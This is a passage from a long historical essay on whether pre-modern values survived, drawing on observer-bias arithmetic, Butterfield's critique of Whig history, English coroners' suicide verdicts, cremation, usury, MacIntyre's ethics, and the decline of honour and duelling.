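|---|---|---|---|
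| Untouched | 25 | 90% | 22.5 |
| Reinterpreted | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Replaced | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Abandoned | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

(The half values are averages.) The observer counts every value except the abandoned ones as a survivor, which gives 54 survivors out of 60, or 90 per cent.

The true figures are much lower. The lenient survival rate, which counts replaced values as survivors, is 70 per cent. The strict rate, which counts only values whose guidance people kept, is 40 per cent. Both rates include the 25 untouched values. Among the 75 exposed values, the lenient rate is 60 per cent. The strict rate is 20 per cent, because only 15 of them were reinterpreted.

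The observer could correct much of this without new evidence. If the observer stopped counting replaced values as survivors, the observed rate would fall to 36 out of 60, or 60 per cent. Leaving out the untouched values as well would lower it to 13.5 out of 37.5, or 36 per cent. The remaining gap between 36 per cent and the true 20 per cent comes from values the observer never noticed, so re-examining the 60 on the list cannot close it.

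In general, let *U*, *R*, *P* and *A* be the numbers of untouched, reinterpreted, replaced and abandoned values, and let *u*, *r*, *p* and *a* be the shares of each that the observer notices. If the observer counts everything but the abandoned values as survivors, then:

observed rate = (*uU* + *rR* + *pP*) / (*uU* + *rR* + *pP* + *aA*)

In the example, the true ratio of survivors to losses is 70 to 30. The observer notices about 77 per cent of the survivors (54 of 70) but only 20 per cent of the losses (6 of 30), so survivors are about 3.9 times as likely to be on the list. Multiplying the true ratio by 3.9 gives the observed ratio of 54 to 6, or nine to one.

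The distortion comes from this multiplier, not from how much the observer notices overall. Someone who noticed half as many values of every kind would still arrive at 90 per cent, and someone who noticed survivors and losses equally often would get the right lenient rate on average, even from a small sample. We can therefore infer little about the true rate from an observed rate of 90 per cent alone. It could result from a true rate of 90 per cent with no bias, or from a true rate of 50 per cent if survivors were nine times as easy to notice as losses.

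### When lost values are easier to notice

The multiplier can also be less than one. Lost values may be strange enough to be memorable, while the ones that lasted are so ordinary that nobody mentions them. Suppose a different observer of the same 100 values notices 80 per cent of the abandoned ones, 60 per cent of the replaced ones, and 30 per cent of those that were untouched or reinterpreted. This observer lists 24 abandoned values, 18 replaced ones and 12 others. Counting the last two groups as survivors gives 30 out of 54, or about 56 per cent, which is below the true lenient rate of 70 per cent.

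The table compares the two observers. The strict rates apply if each observer recognises the replaced values as replaced. The last two rows apply if each observer also leaves out the untouched values.

| Survival rate | True | Observer who overlooks lost values | Observer drawn to lost values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, all values | 70% | 90% | 56% |
| Strict, all values | 40% | 60% | 22% |
| Lenient, exposed values only | 60% | 84% | 48% |
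| Strict, exposed values only | 20% | 36% | 10% |

The second observer's 56 per cent is still higher than the true strict rate of 40 per cent. An observer can notice too many lost values and still overstate survival if they mistake replaced values for ones that kept their content.

Some evidence suggests that historians are more like the second observer. Thomas's book has "decline" in its title, but Machielsen and Pfeffer point out that most of its 22 chapters vividly describe magical beliefs, and that many readers still remember where they were when they first encountered it. Dmitri Levitin observed in the *Literary Review* that television producers use demons, fairies and witches as the easiest way to signal that a story is set in the distant past. He thought it no coincidence that historians of the pre-modern world had been "rather obsessed" with magic. A history of the pleasure people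 in 1600 took in seeing their friends would have been harder to publish.

Psychologists may have a similar habit when they compare cultures. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) wrote in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* that researchers, themselves included, had focused almost entirely on differences in what people value most. When Schwartz and Bardi looked for similarities instead, they found striking agreement. People in most societies ranked honesty and other ways of being good to others as especially important, and wealth and power as much less important, though they agreed less about pleasure.

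This finding concerns living societies, which may have influenced one another, so it can't establish what people valued before Copernicus. It also uses broad descriptions, and two societies that both rank honesty highly can still disagree about whether it forbids lying to an enemy. But it is a good example of researchers overlooking agreement because they were looking for something else.

The direction of the bias is therefore an empirical question, and it may differ between observers. Someone on an internet forum who thinks of physics students is probably drawing on their own life, where nearly all the values they meet are ones that survived. Someone who has spent years reading about witchcraft trials has mostly met values that didn't. Neither can correct the bias without estimating how much more often they notice one kind of value than the other.

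### Butterfield and the Whig historians

The British historian Herbert Butterfield worried about a version of the first observer's mistake. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), he criticised the habit of studying the past "with one eye, so to speak, upon the present". Historians with this habit divide people into those who helped progress and those who hindered it. (The Whigs were the political party that saw itself in the first group.) In the sixteenth century, for example, they see Protestants as fighting for the future and Catholics for the past. They can find a hundred quotations, taken out of context, in which Martin Luther sounds like an early friend of modern liberty. Butterfield thought it better to see the modern world as the result of a clash between the two sides, and perhaps a result neither wanted.

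He warned that a short history written on this principle is circular. The historian leaves out whatever has no bearing on the present, finds that everything left leads up to the present, and reports this as a lesson of history. The argument that human values survived can be circular in the same way. Anyone asking whether the values that mattered in 1500 are still with us has to decide which ones mattered. If they decide by asking which values matter to people now, they will find that nearly all of them survived, whatever actually happened.

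More research doesn't necessarily help, because the historian can select from the new material in the same way. Suppose someone discovers a diary from 1500 that is full of fear about dying without a priest but has one tender page about a sick daughter. A writer looking for enduring human values will quote the page about the daughter.

Butterfield's remedy was to ask what was important to the people of the time. His example was the quarrel between the fourth-century theologians Arius and Athanasius, which came down to a diphthong in a Greek word about Christ's relation to God. He wrote that historians haven't understood these men until they see why that diphthong had to be the most urgent matter in the universe to them. A list of fourth-century values made this way would include correct belief about the nature of God near the top, though a list based on modern values might leave it out.

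Historians can't follow this advice completely. Butterfield accepted that they can't step entirely outside their own age, and the historian of science Rupert Hall argued that nobody in his field could follow Butterfield's rules at all. Asking whether values survived also requires some hindsight, because nobody in 1500 could have known which beliefs people would later revise. This hindsight seems harmless if historians use it only to pick out the belief. For example, a historian can use modern astronomy to identify a mistaken belief about the heavens, then use sources from the time to find out what people valued because of it.

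There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Butterfield. First, he gave little idea of how common the mistake was, and as the president of the American Historical Association pointed out in a 2012 column, he cited none of the historians he criticised. Second, he said that the historian's chief aim is to explain how the past differed from the present. A historian who took this literally would avoid the Whig historians' error by writing mainly about differences, and readers could conclude that more had been lost than was.

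### Care for children in the old sources

Someone who thinks the record is sound can reply that some continuities don't come from a modern list, because people wrote them down at the time. In 1 BC a man called Hilarion wrote from Alexandria to his wife, Alis. In the translation in Diotima's *Oxyrhynchus, Egypt, 1 B.C.*, he begs her to take care of their little child, promises to send money as soon as he gets his wages, tells her not to worry and asks how he could forget her. The translation at Papyri.info is much the same. A modern reader can recognise a father who is anxious about his child without reinterpreting the letter.

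But Hilarion's next instruction is that if Alis gives birth to a boy, she should let him live, and if it is a girl, she should expose her, which meant leaving her outside to die unless someone took her in. The letter is good evidence both that people cared for children two thousand years ago and that Hilarion didn't think every newborn was owed this care. Selection can happen even within one letter, if a writer collecting examples of parental love quotes the first instruction and leaves out the second.

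Historians have tested this continuity more thoroughly for England because an influential group of scholars had denied it. Philippe Ariès had argued that medieval people had no idea of childhood. Lawrence Stone argued that parents in early modern England avoided becoming attached to their infants because as many as half of those infants may have died (Folger Shakespeare Library, *How much has parenting actually changed since Shakespeare's time?*, 2017).

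Linda Pollock challenged this view in *Forgotten Children* (1983), using diaries and autobiographies written between 1500 and 1900. According to Leites (1986), she concluded that English parents' devotion and care did not change in any important way over those four centuries. Hugh Cunningham, whose history of childhood covers a similar period, found evidence of love throughout, and of grief at children's frequent deaths. He concluded that there was as much continuity as change in how adults and children actually treated each other.

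This dispute is a real case of the opposite bias, in which lost records can make an old value look like a recent invention. Scholars had concluded that a feeling was absent from the past, and later researchers found it in the sources. Missing records may have contributed to the mistake. Her Half of History's *The Discovery of Childhood* (2023) reports that some of Ariès's critics think the amount of surviving evidence changed in later centuries, not whether there had been anything to record.

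The evidence is limited because Pollock's diarists were people who could write and had time to, and *Child Rearing and Childhood* cautions that how most peasants and labourers felt about their children is largely conjecture. A reader commenting on Works in Progress' *Did medieval people love their children* also distinguished a lasting feeling from a lasting idea of childhood, so part of Ariès's claim may still hold. According to Leites, Ariès meant that medieval people had no separate world made for children, in which adults kept certain knowledge from them. This could be true even if parents were as fond of their children as they are now.

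The larger limitation is that care for children was probably never at risk from a scientific revolution. Her Half of History also mentions a biological argument that human babies are so helpless that the species would have died out if parents hadn't cared about them. If so, the feeling is far older than any theory of the cosmos and didn't depend on one. The diaries show that some apparent continuities aren't products of selection, but care for children belongs in the untouched group. In the invented example, increasing the number of untouched values from 25 to 50 would leave the strict rate among the 75 exposed ones at 20 per cent. To raise that figure, someone would need to find old sources in which people tied a value to the soul or the order of the heavens, and later ones in which people who had given up that belief still lived by the value.

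## What happened to values tied to souls and a purposeful cosmos?

English coroners left records that come close to this. When someone died suddenly or violently, the coroner called a jury of local men to view the body and hear witnesses. If the jurors found that the death was a suicide, they also had to decide whether the person was to blame. The law hardly changed between about 1500 and the early nineteenth century, but beliefs about the soul and the devil did. The verdicts therefore show, in thousands of cases, what people did with a value that had depended on those beliefs.

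### The crime of self-murder

People in Tudor England regarded suicide as a kind of murder prompted by the devil (MacDonald 1989, *The Medicalization of Suicide in England*). Preachers taught that people who killed themselves had despaired of God, and so lacked the faith needed to be saved. Many people took the devil's part literally. Between 1597 and 1634 the healer Richard Napier noted that 139 of his patients felt "tempted" to kill themselves, and some of them had seen or heard the tempter (MacDonald 1986, *The Secularization of Suicide in England 1660-1800*).

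Jurors in suicide cases could return a verdict of *felo de se* ("felon of himself"), which meant that the person had been sane and was guilty, or *non compos mentis* ("not of sound mind"), which meant that they were innocent. After a guilty verdict, the crown, or a local lord who held the right, took the dead person's movable goods. John Bolton, a Cumberland tenant farmer who died in 1648, left an estate worth more than £58, but his widow received only a cow worth £2 10s. By custom, people buried the body at a crossroads or under a road, face down and with a wooden stake through it, because they thought a suicide's ghost was restless and malevolent. The stake may not have been a national custom. In *Varying Forms of Ambivalence*, a review of a book by the historian R. A. Houston, Cressy reports that people used it only in the south-east.

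The law thus combined a wish to prevent suicide with blame for the dead person and fear that the body was a source of spiritual pollution. These three attitudes did not all have the same outcome.

### Three centuries of verdicts

Before 1660, juries found fewer than 2 per cent of suicides insane. In sixteenth-century inquests from Nottinghamshire and Essex, they excused two people out of 170. Jurors had often heard evidence of illness, and medical writers had long linked suicide with melancholy, which included what people now call depression. But clergymen and scholars called melancholy "the devil's bath", because they thought Satan preyed on people who were low. A jury that heard a man had been gloomy for weeks was likely to count this against him.

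The share of insanity verdicts then rose for more than a century.

| Decade | Verdicts of insanity | Verdicts in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1660s | 8.4% | 629 |
| 1680s | 15.8% | 433 |
| 1700s | 42.5% | 354 |
| 1720s | 75% | 28 |
| 1740s | 61% | 77 |
| 1750s | almost 80% | 147 |
| 1760s | over 90% | 330 |
| 1780s | over 97% | 528 |
| 1790s | over 97% | 459 |

(The sample sizes and the percentages for the 1720s and 1740s are from MacDonald's 1986 tables. The other percentages are from the 1989 article, which differs from those tables by less than half a point.)

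Until 1714 the figures cover inquests that coroners all over England sent to the court of King's Bench. Coroners then gradually stopped sending them, so the later evidence is thinner and depends on a few places whose records survive. Norwich supplied about half of the verdicts from the 1740s, and Greater London supplied 360 of the 528 from the 1780s. Local interests also affected verdicts. In one part of Cumberland, where the lords guarded their right to suicides' goods, juries still condemned almost half of the 39 people who died by suicide between 1700 and 1775. But by the last third of the eighteenth century, insanity was the usual verdict everywhere MacDonald looked.

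Missing cases probably make the change look smaller than it was. Later juries often recorded a drowning as an accident, or wrote only that they had found someone dead. Some of these deaths were surely suicides that the jurors preferred not to call suicides, and the table doesn't include this kind of leniency.

### Why juries stopped condemning

MacDonald thinks many jurors in the late seventeenth century chose the insanity verdict largely to protect the family's property. Jurors were often neighbours of the dead person, and if the crown took a craftsman's tools, the parish might have to support his children. In 1668 a cousin of the diarist Samuel Pepys stripped her house of its goods as her husband lay dying after trying to take his own life, and Pepys carried some flagons home for her.

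Juries helped such families by undervaluing goods or not mentioning them. In the early 1660s, 36.5 per cent of inquests listed goods of some value, but by 1710–14 only 7.7 per cent did. This was partly because juries returned more insanity verdicts, which left the crown with nothing to claim. But even when juries found the person guilty, the share of inquests that listed goods fell from almost 40 per cent to under 13. For decades, then, many jurors kept condemning the dead but spared their families, out of a sympathy for their neighbours that had never depended on belief in the devil.

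The government had also lost some of its power to stop them. Royal officials had brought more than 400 actions in Star Chamber to recover suicides' goods, but Parliament abolished that court in 1641. A 1693 law meant to protect landowners' claims against those of the crown then made it harder for King's Bench to pursue offenders.

Physicians had little to do with the change. MacDonald knew of only one, William Rowley in 1788, who argued in print that everyone who died by suicide was insane. In Norwich and Wiltshire, coroners with medical training seem to have been more willing than others to find guilt. No new medical theory was necessary, because people had always accepted that melancholy played a part in suicide. Once educated people stopped believing that the devil played a part too, they were left with illness as the explanation.

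MacDonald gives a largely political explanation of why they stopped believing in it. After the civil wars of the 1640s, the governing classes detested the radical Protestants they called "enthusiasts" and feared Catholics. Both groups claimed miraculous gifts, so it suited church and state to deny that spirits often interfered in daily life. The new science made this denial more plausible, but MacDonald did not think that science, philosophy and literature were decisive, even together. No discovery had shown that the devil did not exist, and many ordinary people went on believing in him. Methodist preachers were still describing his temptations in the late eighteenth century.

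### Did the jurors believe their own verdicts?

In *Explanations for death by suicide in northern Britain*, Houston rejects the idea that English people came to see suicide as an illness. He argues that the insanity verdict was a fiction that protected the dead person's property and reputation. In other courts, jurors of the same middling rank demanded real evidence before they accepted that someone was mad. Lawyers scorned the verdict, and William Hawkins objected in 1716 that if suicide was so unnatural that it proved insanity, murdering one's own child would prove it too. The few medical men who testified at inquests in northern England mostly described injuries and said little about the person's mind.

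Other evidence suggests that jurors chose verdicts for their consequences. When Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, died by suicide in 1822, his widow hoped for a funeral in Westminster Abbey, but a guilty verdict could have meant burial at a crossroads. The Victorian Web reports that one juror suggested they all take off their shoes and tiptoe past her door on the way to view the body. The jury found him insane. After a porter in the Prince of Wales's household died in 1799, a jury called his death a misfortune, probably to avoid a royal scandal, according to the University of Cambridge's *Growing old in Georgian England*.

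In *The Ageing Body, Memory-Loss and Suicide in Georgian England*, the Cambridge historian Ella Sbaraini (2021) studied 106 inquests on people aged fifty or over. Juries returned insanity verdicts in 97.2 per cent of them, but Sbaraini argues that many of the dead had seen suicide as a rational response to pain, failing strength and dependence on others. Witnesses reported the dead people's words after the event, and some cases support both views. Edward Hearne, a 74-year-old upholsterer with a failing memory, feared that he and his wife would become destitute because he could no longer work as he used to, but he had also asked her to get him into a madhouse for a month to put his head right.

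In 1760 a Westminster jury decided that an unidentified man found in the Serpentine, a lake in Hyde Park, had been a lunatic, though nobody could tell them anything about his mind. Later juries did the same for other unidentified people. These jurors were not protecting families they knew. They may not have believed that the dead were insane, and may only have wanted to spare a stranger a shameful burial. Either way, they no longer felt that they had to condemn people for killing themselves.

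Juries still condemned people they wanted to punish for something else. David Mendes died in 1793 while under suspicion of murdering his uncle and his uncle's wife. The jurors returned a verdict of *felo de se*, and his body went into a roadside grave of the old kind. By then the old verdict was mainly a way to punish criminals who had escaped trial, which MacDonald notes seems to have been its original purpose in the Middle Ages.

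The concern for life survived largely untouched, because people can want to save a neighbour without believing in the devil. In 1738 the *Newcastle Courant* criticised the "ignorant opinion" that nobody should interfere with a person who had attempted suicide. People eventually abandoned the fear of pollution too, but it took a long time. The last highway burial seems to have been in June 1823, the year Parliament ended the practice. In 1852 a Scottish writer still described a popular repugnance to burying suicides in consecrated ground.

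It is harder to judge whether blame for suicide survived. In coroners' verdicts, illness replaced blame almost completely, but outside the court many people went on blaming the dead. Newspapers often treated suicide as a failure of character, and attempted suicide remained a crime in England until 1961. The meaning of "insane" was also unclear. Forbes Winslow's *The Anatomy of Suicide* (1840) attributed all suicides to temporary insanity, and an anonymous reviewer pointed out that this was true by definition if every crime against nature counted as insanity.

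The size of the change also depends on the starting date. MacDonald believed that juries seldom enforced the law before 1500, which would make the severe period less than two centuries long. If so, comparing 1400 with 1800 would show much less change than comparing 1600 with 1800. According to Cressy, Houston thinks that later research has disproved MacDonald's view and that attitudes were ambivalent throughout.

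### From burial to cremation

Christians had another reason to care about dead bodies. They traditionally believed that God would physically raise the dead on the last day, and until then the dead lay in the churchyard. Burning was for heretics and suspected witches. In 1874 the bishop of Lincoln, Christopher Wordsworth, preached against cremation as a heathen practice. Knight notes in *Cremation and Christianity* that Wordsworth's biographers later insisted he had worried that cremation would weaken people's belief in resurrection, and had never thought that fire could prevent it.

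Within about a century, most people in Britain had switched from burial to cremation. The figures below come from Knight, UK Parliament's *The start of a new way to end* and, for the latest year, FBCA's *Death and cremation statistics* (2025).

| Year | Cremations in the UK |
|---|---|
| 1885 | 3 in total |
| 1902 | under 0.1% of deaths |
| 1919 | 0.35% |
| 1968 | over half |
| 1982 | two thirds |
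| 2010 | 73% |
| 2024 | 80.6% |

Supporters of cremation first argued that it was more hygienic, since Victorians believed that bad air from overcrowded graveyards spread disease. Supporters also worried about the land used for burials. Edward Hicks, who later became bishop of Lincoln, wrote in 1908 that one cemetery in Salford held as many bodies as the borough had living residents. But hardly anyone chose cremation in the decades when reformers pressed these arguments most strongly, so hygiene can't explain most of the growth in cremation.

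Cost fits the dates better. *Shifting Aesthetics* (Amadei, 2023) quotes a text from the cremation movement which predicted that in the end "the great motive power will be an economic one". Cremation was usually cheaper than burial, and the family didn't have to buy a plot or maintain a grave. But cost alone is unlikely to explain why the cremation rate in 2024 was 83 per cent in England and Wales and only 24.2 per cent in Northern Ireland. A shortage of crematoria doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Belfast's crematorium was working at 55 per cent of its capacity in 1991, thirty years after it opened. In 1964 its superintendent attributed the low demand to tradition and unfamiliarity.

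Belief in bodily resurrection had weakened well before most people chose cremation. The army chaplain G. A. Studdert Kennedy wrote in 1918, after years of seeing mutilated bodies, that nobody could now believe the dead would rise whole from the trenches and shell holes. The cremation rate was still 0.35 per cent in 1919. It rose quickly only from the 1940s, by which time several bishops had chosen cremation for themselves. In 1944 the bishops of the Canterbury province agreed that the practice had "no theological significance". The likeliest explanation is that fading belief made cremation acceptable, and cost and convenience then made it popular. The belief had faded partly because of the First World War, and no scientific discovery had refuted it.

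The Catholic Church changed its rule on cremation without changing its belief. When it banned cremation in 1886, it conceded that burning a body was not intrinsically wrong. It objected mainly to the Freemasons, who were promoting cremation in Italy to weaken the Church's control over death. In July 1963 the Vatican allowed Catholics to choose cremation as long as their reasons weren't anti-Christian. Estimated Catholic cremations in Britain rose from about 1,000 in 1965 to 8,000 in 1970.

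These Catholics could still expect a bodily resurrection, so their turn to cremation isn't evidence of an ontological crisis. They still have a duty to honour a body that God will raise, and they now have a second way to fulfil it, though the Church still requires them to bury the ashes in a consecrated place. People who stopped believing in a physical resurrection abandoned the duty to bury the body to await it. But they still treat the remains with respect, and a historian who looked only at the cremation rate couldn't tell the two groups apart.

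### A world in which everything had its place

The old view of suicide belonged to a larger picture of the universe. MacDonald mentions the "Elizabethan world picture", a medieval cosmology that ranked all things and forces. Much of it went back to Aristotle, who thought that each kind of matter had a natural place. On his account, a stone falls because it belongs at the centre of the universe, and a flame rises because it belongs near the heavens. He also thought that the stars and planets were made of something better than anything on Earth and moved in perfect circles.

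Aristotle also thought that living things and their parts had natural purposes. An acorn's purpose is to become an oak, and an eye's is to see. Medieval Christians added that God had arranged these purposes, so acting against one also meant defying God. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, for example, argued that lying was wrong because words are by nature signs of what the speaker thinks.

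Ideas about rank and obedience also drew on the belief in a purposeful cosmos. In 1547 the English government issued a sermon on obedience for priests to read aloud in church. It began with the order God had given to the heavens, the earth and the waters, then moved on to kings and subjects, masters and servants. It taught that subjects could refuse a command to sin but must never rebel, even against a wicked ruler. Laws also reserved certain fabrics and colours for people of high rank, so that everyone could see each person's place in society.

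The ban on usury, which originally meant charging any interest on a loan, had a similar basis. Aristotle wrote that the purpose of money was exchange, and that making money from money itself was the most unnatural way to get rich. Aquinas added that money, like wine, is consumed when someone uses it, so a lender who asks for both repayment and a fee is charging twice. In 1179 a Church council denied Christian burial to notorious usurers.

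These duties began to weaken before many people accepted the new astronomy, so its acceptance doesn't explain their decline. Parliament first allowed interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, only two years after Copernicus published his theory. It banned interest again in 1552, then allowed it again for good in 1571. It repealed the dress laws in 1604, before astronomers used telescopes. Merchants needed credit, and the Protestant reformer John Calvin had already rejected the argument that money cannot naturally produce more money.

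Rank, however, long outlasted the old cosmos. The popular hymn "All Things Bright and Beautiful" appeared in 1848, more than 160 years after Newton published his laws of motion. In one verse, since dropped from many hymn books, God made the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate, and "ordered their estate".

Usury is a fairly clear case of replacement. People still use the word as a condemnation, but they now mean excessive interest. Medieval theologians would have forbidden a loan to a wealthy merchant at 3 per cent unless one of their recognised exceptions applied, whereas hardly any Christian now thinks such a loan wrong. Their arguments applied just as much to loans between rich men, which counts against the view that the point had always been to protect the poor from exploitation and that the value therefore survived. Obedience has changed in a similar way. Most people still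 think they should obey the law, but few would now say that subjects may never resist a tyrant.

### How purpose left physics

*From the Closed World to the Infinite Universe* (1957), by the historian of science Alexandre Koyré, is the best-known account of how scientists gave up the old cosmos. They had pictured the universe as finite and arranged by value, with the heavy, imperfect Earth at the bottom and the perfect stars at the top. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, they came to see it as boundless and subject to the same laws everywhere.

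Koyré described two connected changes. Astronomers and philosophers abandoned the idea of an ordered cosmos with separate rules for heaven and Earth. They also came to think of space as geometers do, as uniform in all directions, with no part of it the natural home of anything. Physicists could then no longer say that a stone falls because it belongs at the centre. They explained its motion by forces and stopped appealing to perfection, harmony or purpose. Koyré called the final result "the divorce of the world of value and the world of facts".

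Newton did not set out to remove God from the workings of the planets. He believed that God was present throughout space and sometimes had to correct their motions. Leibniz complained that this made God a poor clockmaker. Later mathematicians used Newton's physics to show that the planets did not need these corrections.

Koyré's history covers a small number of learned men, and purpose survived longer elsewhere in science. The chemist Robert Boyle defended it in a book published in 1688, a year after Newton's *Principia*. Naturalists kept explaining eyes and wings by a designer's intentions until Darwin offered an alternative in 1859. Someone could accept Newton's account of falling stones and still think that God had given people purposes. Koyré explains why a philosopher could no longer support a duty by pointing to the layout of the heavens, but he doesn't show that anyone stopped observing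 a duty for that reason.

### Are moral words fragments of a lost system?

Alasdair MacIntyre thought the loss of purpose had damaged morality even where people went on using the same words. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that the older ethics had three parts: human nature as it is, human nature as it could be if people fulfilled their purpose, and moral rules for getting from one to the other. Protestant theologians and the new scientists both attacked Aristotle, and together they discredited the idea of a natural human purpose. Philosophers were left with the rules and with human nature as it is. They tried to derive the rules from that nature, which MacIntyre thought was bound to fail because the rules were meant to correct it.

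He used words like "watch" to explain what a purpose had contributed. If a watch keeps bad time, it follows that it is a bad watch, because telling the time is what watches are for. If human beings also have a purpose, facts about someone's life can show in the same way whether that person is living well. If they don't, no list of facts seems to settle what anyone ought to do. MacIntyre thought this was why modern arguments about war and abortion never end. Each side starts from a fragment of some older system, such as rights or the general welfare, and they have no shared way to weigh one fragment against another. (He also compared modern moral words to Hawaiian taboos whose original point people had forgotten.)

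Elizabeth Anscombe's similar argument about "ought" seemed to leave ordinary promise-keeping unchanged, but she also identified a difference in conduct. The older Christian ethics ruled out some acts whatever the consequences, such as knowingly having an innocent person executed. She complained that every well-known English moral philosopher since Henry Sidgwick, who died in 1900, would allow such an act if enough depended on it. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. If she was right, the words "murder is wrong" no longer rule out everything they once did, and the absolute ban counts as replaced. But her evidence was what philosophers wrote, and Christian armies had been killing the inhabitants of captured towns for centuries while the ban was supposedly in force.

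One reply is that moral words still work without the old framework. "Disaster" once referred to an unlucky star, and people who reject astrology still use it. Similarly, someone who hears "you ought to give the money back" knows what the speaker wants and what would count as doing it. MacIntyre himself observed that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century philosophers agreed to a surprising extent about what morality required, though they disagreed about why. Hume and Kant, for example, both thought people should keep their promises. By the conduct test, this agreement is evidence that the values survived.

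Some psychological research suggests that many moral beliefs never depended much on the religious framework around them. In the 1980s and 1990s, Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel asked religious children, including Amish children, what would be permissible if God had made no rule about it. The children generally said that working on the Sabbath would then be all right, but most said that hitting or stealing would still be wrong. This research doesn't show how medieval adults thought, but the children did share their belief in a God who gives commands.

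The philosopher Jeffrey Stout answered MacIntyre's point about endless disagreement in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). He thought that people notice moral disputes because they take for granted the many more things they agree about, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. On this view, MacIntyre noticed the losses more readily than the survivals. MacIntyre could answer that people may well use moral words with confidence, but his complaint was that they can't justify them to anyone who starts from different premises.

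Whether a value has survived depends more on whether people still act on it than on whether they can defend it. But the justification for a value can also determine which cases it covers. Aquinas held that because every lie misuses speech, it is wrong to lie even to save someone's life, although one may avoid answering. Today most people would lie to a murderer about where his intended victim was hiding, and would think less of anyone who refused to. Many people in the thirteenth century would probably have told the same lie, but a strict priest would have expected them to confess it.

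## What happened to honour and ritual purity?

European noblemen were expected to follow a code of honour as well as the Church's rules, and the two often conflicted. The French political writer Tocqueville observed in *Democracy in America* that people could think a man virtuous for refusing a duel and still think him dishonoured. Honour has since lost most of its influence in Western Europe, as have rules of ritual purity, which told people what they must not eat, touch or mix. But honour probably owed little to any theory that science overturned, and some psychologists think a concern with purity is still common, so these may not be clear examples of values that science ended.

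### Honour and dignity

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah defines honour as a right to respect under a shared code. The code requires different things of different people. In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman had to accept a challenge from another gentleman. If a man of the lower orders challenged him, he was to refuse and beat the man with a horsewhip. The horsewhip was a sign of rank because knights had once ridden into battle while common soldiers walked. In *Honour*, the anthropologist Pitt-Rivers (1997) describes Mediterranean societies where a man's honour also depended on the sexual reputation of his wife and mother.

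*Honor* (Demetriou, 2023) distinguishes the honour that members of a group compete for from the honour they all share equally. An obscure academic has won little of the competitive kind but has nothing to be ashamed of. A plagiarist loses the shared kind by breaking the rules that academics must follow to be respectable.

Honour also depends on recognition. The philosopher Tamler Sommers, in a passage quoted in *Book Review*, writes that honour is real only when others acknowledge it. Appiah would add that an honourable person wants to deserve respect as well as receive it, and would feel ashamed of cheating even if nobody found out. But the standard for deserving respect comes from a particular group's code.

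Dignity, in the modern sense, is worth that every person has by being human, and an insult can't take it away. The sociologist Peter Berger argued in a 1970 essay, *On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honour*, that dignity had replaced honour. Herrman's *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes his contrast between honour as an expression of status and dignity as belonging to "the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms".

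According to *The Slighting of Dignity* (2018), Berger and his co-authors attributed the decline of honour to modernisation. In older societies, people found their identity in a role, such as knight or father. As technology and trade made it easier to move and to change occupation, people came to think of their real selves as separate from their roles. Berger and his co-authors also found this idea in the Hebrew Bible and in Greek tragedy, so they didn't think modern people had invented it. On their account, dignity was an old value that grew in importance as honour declined.

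### What should a person do after an insult?

Suppose one gentleman calls another a liar in a London coffee house in 1750. Under the code of honour, the insulted man must challenge him to a duel or lose the respect of other gentlemen. Under the standard of dignity, the insult is wrong but doesn't lower the victim's worth. He can demand an apology, sue or walk away, but he shouldn't try to kill the man who insulted him.

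If the same gentleman insults his footman, the code of honour gives the footman no right to satisfaction, but by the standard of dignity the insult is as bad as one to a duke. So honour and dignity differ on who deserves protection from insults and what the victim should do. If dignity took over honour's role in these cases, it replaced honour.

The legal historian Whitman, in *Enforcing Civility and Respect*, gives evidence for the opposite reading. Berger had pointed out that American law does not treat an insult as an injury in itself. But in Germany it can be a crime to call someone a jerk or make a rude gesture, and French law also protects personal honour. Whitman traces both traditions to the aristocratic society of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In his account, Germans and French people became equal by "leveling up", so that everyone can now claim the respect once owed only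 to aristocrats. He thinks that even their laws against hate speech grew partly out of the old law of duelling. Americans levelled down instead, so nobody there can claim that respect.

If Whitman is right, a German who sues over an insult has inherited the nobleman's belief that insults do serious harm, though the nobleman wouldn't have sued. Candea (2019), in *The Duelling Ethic and the Spirit of Libel Law*, studied the Paris court that specialises in press cases. It hears about 200 libel trials a year under an 1881 law that still mentions honour. When Parliament passed that law, writers on duelling commonly held that a man who took a question of honour to court had already lost his honour. French officials sometimes agreed. According to Pitt-Rivers, the minister of war removed an army officer in 1897 for suing a man who had slandered him instead of challenging the man to a duel, even though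 duelling was illegal.

Officers no longer face this choice between their commission and the law. The belief that an insult is a real injury has survived in France and Germany, and the law now applies it to everybody, so that part of honour counts as reinterpreted. The duty to answer the insult in person, at the risk of one's life, has disappeared from the law and from respectable opinion.

### Duels in London

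Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, traced that duty in London through pamphlets, diaries, newspapers and trial reports. Corfield (2019), in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, gives his total as 236 recorded duels between 1660 and 1830, or fewer than three every two years. They were most frequent late in the period, and nearly half took place between 1776 and 1800, at about 4.5 a year.

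By then duels had become much less deadly. Gentlemen fought mainly with swords until the mid-eighteenth century, then switched to pistols within a few decades. The table shows what happened to the participants.

| Outcome for participants | Swords | Pistols |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 22% | 7% |
| Wounded | 25% | 22% |
| Unharmed | 53% | 71% |

(The percentages are Corfield's. She describes them as shares of duels, but Shoemaker counted participants.)

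Both the peak and the death rates depend on what people wrote down. Shoemaker's sources are fuller for the later years, which may exaggerate the rise in duelling. He also warns that duels in which nobody was badly hurt were less likely to be recorded. This is the reverse of Wald's problem with the bombers, because the missing cases here are mostly ones that everyone survived. The true death rates were therefore probably lower than the recorded ones for both weapons. If newspapers became more willing to report harmless duels as the century went on, some of the apparent fall in the death rate could come from better reporting.

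But Shoemaker has other evidence that duellists were trying to do less harm. Gunsmiths were making pistols more accurate at the time, so the weapon alone can't explain why so many people walked away. One officer estimated that even a poor marksman would hit his opponent five times out of six if he could aim properly. Yet gentlemen considered it bad form to aim carefully or practise beforehand, and they didn't use rifled pistols, which shoot straighter. They increasingly fired together at a signal, such as the drop of a handkerchief, which forced them to look away from their target until the last moment.

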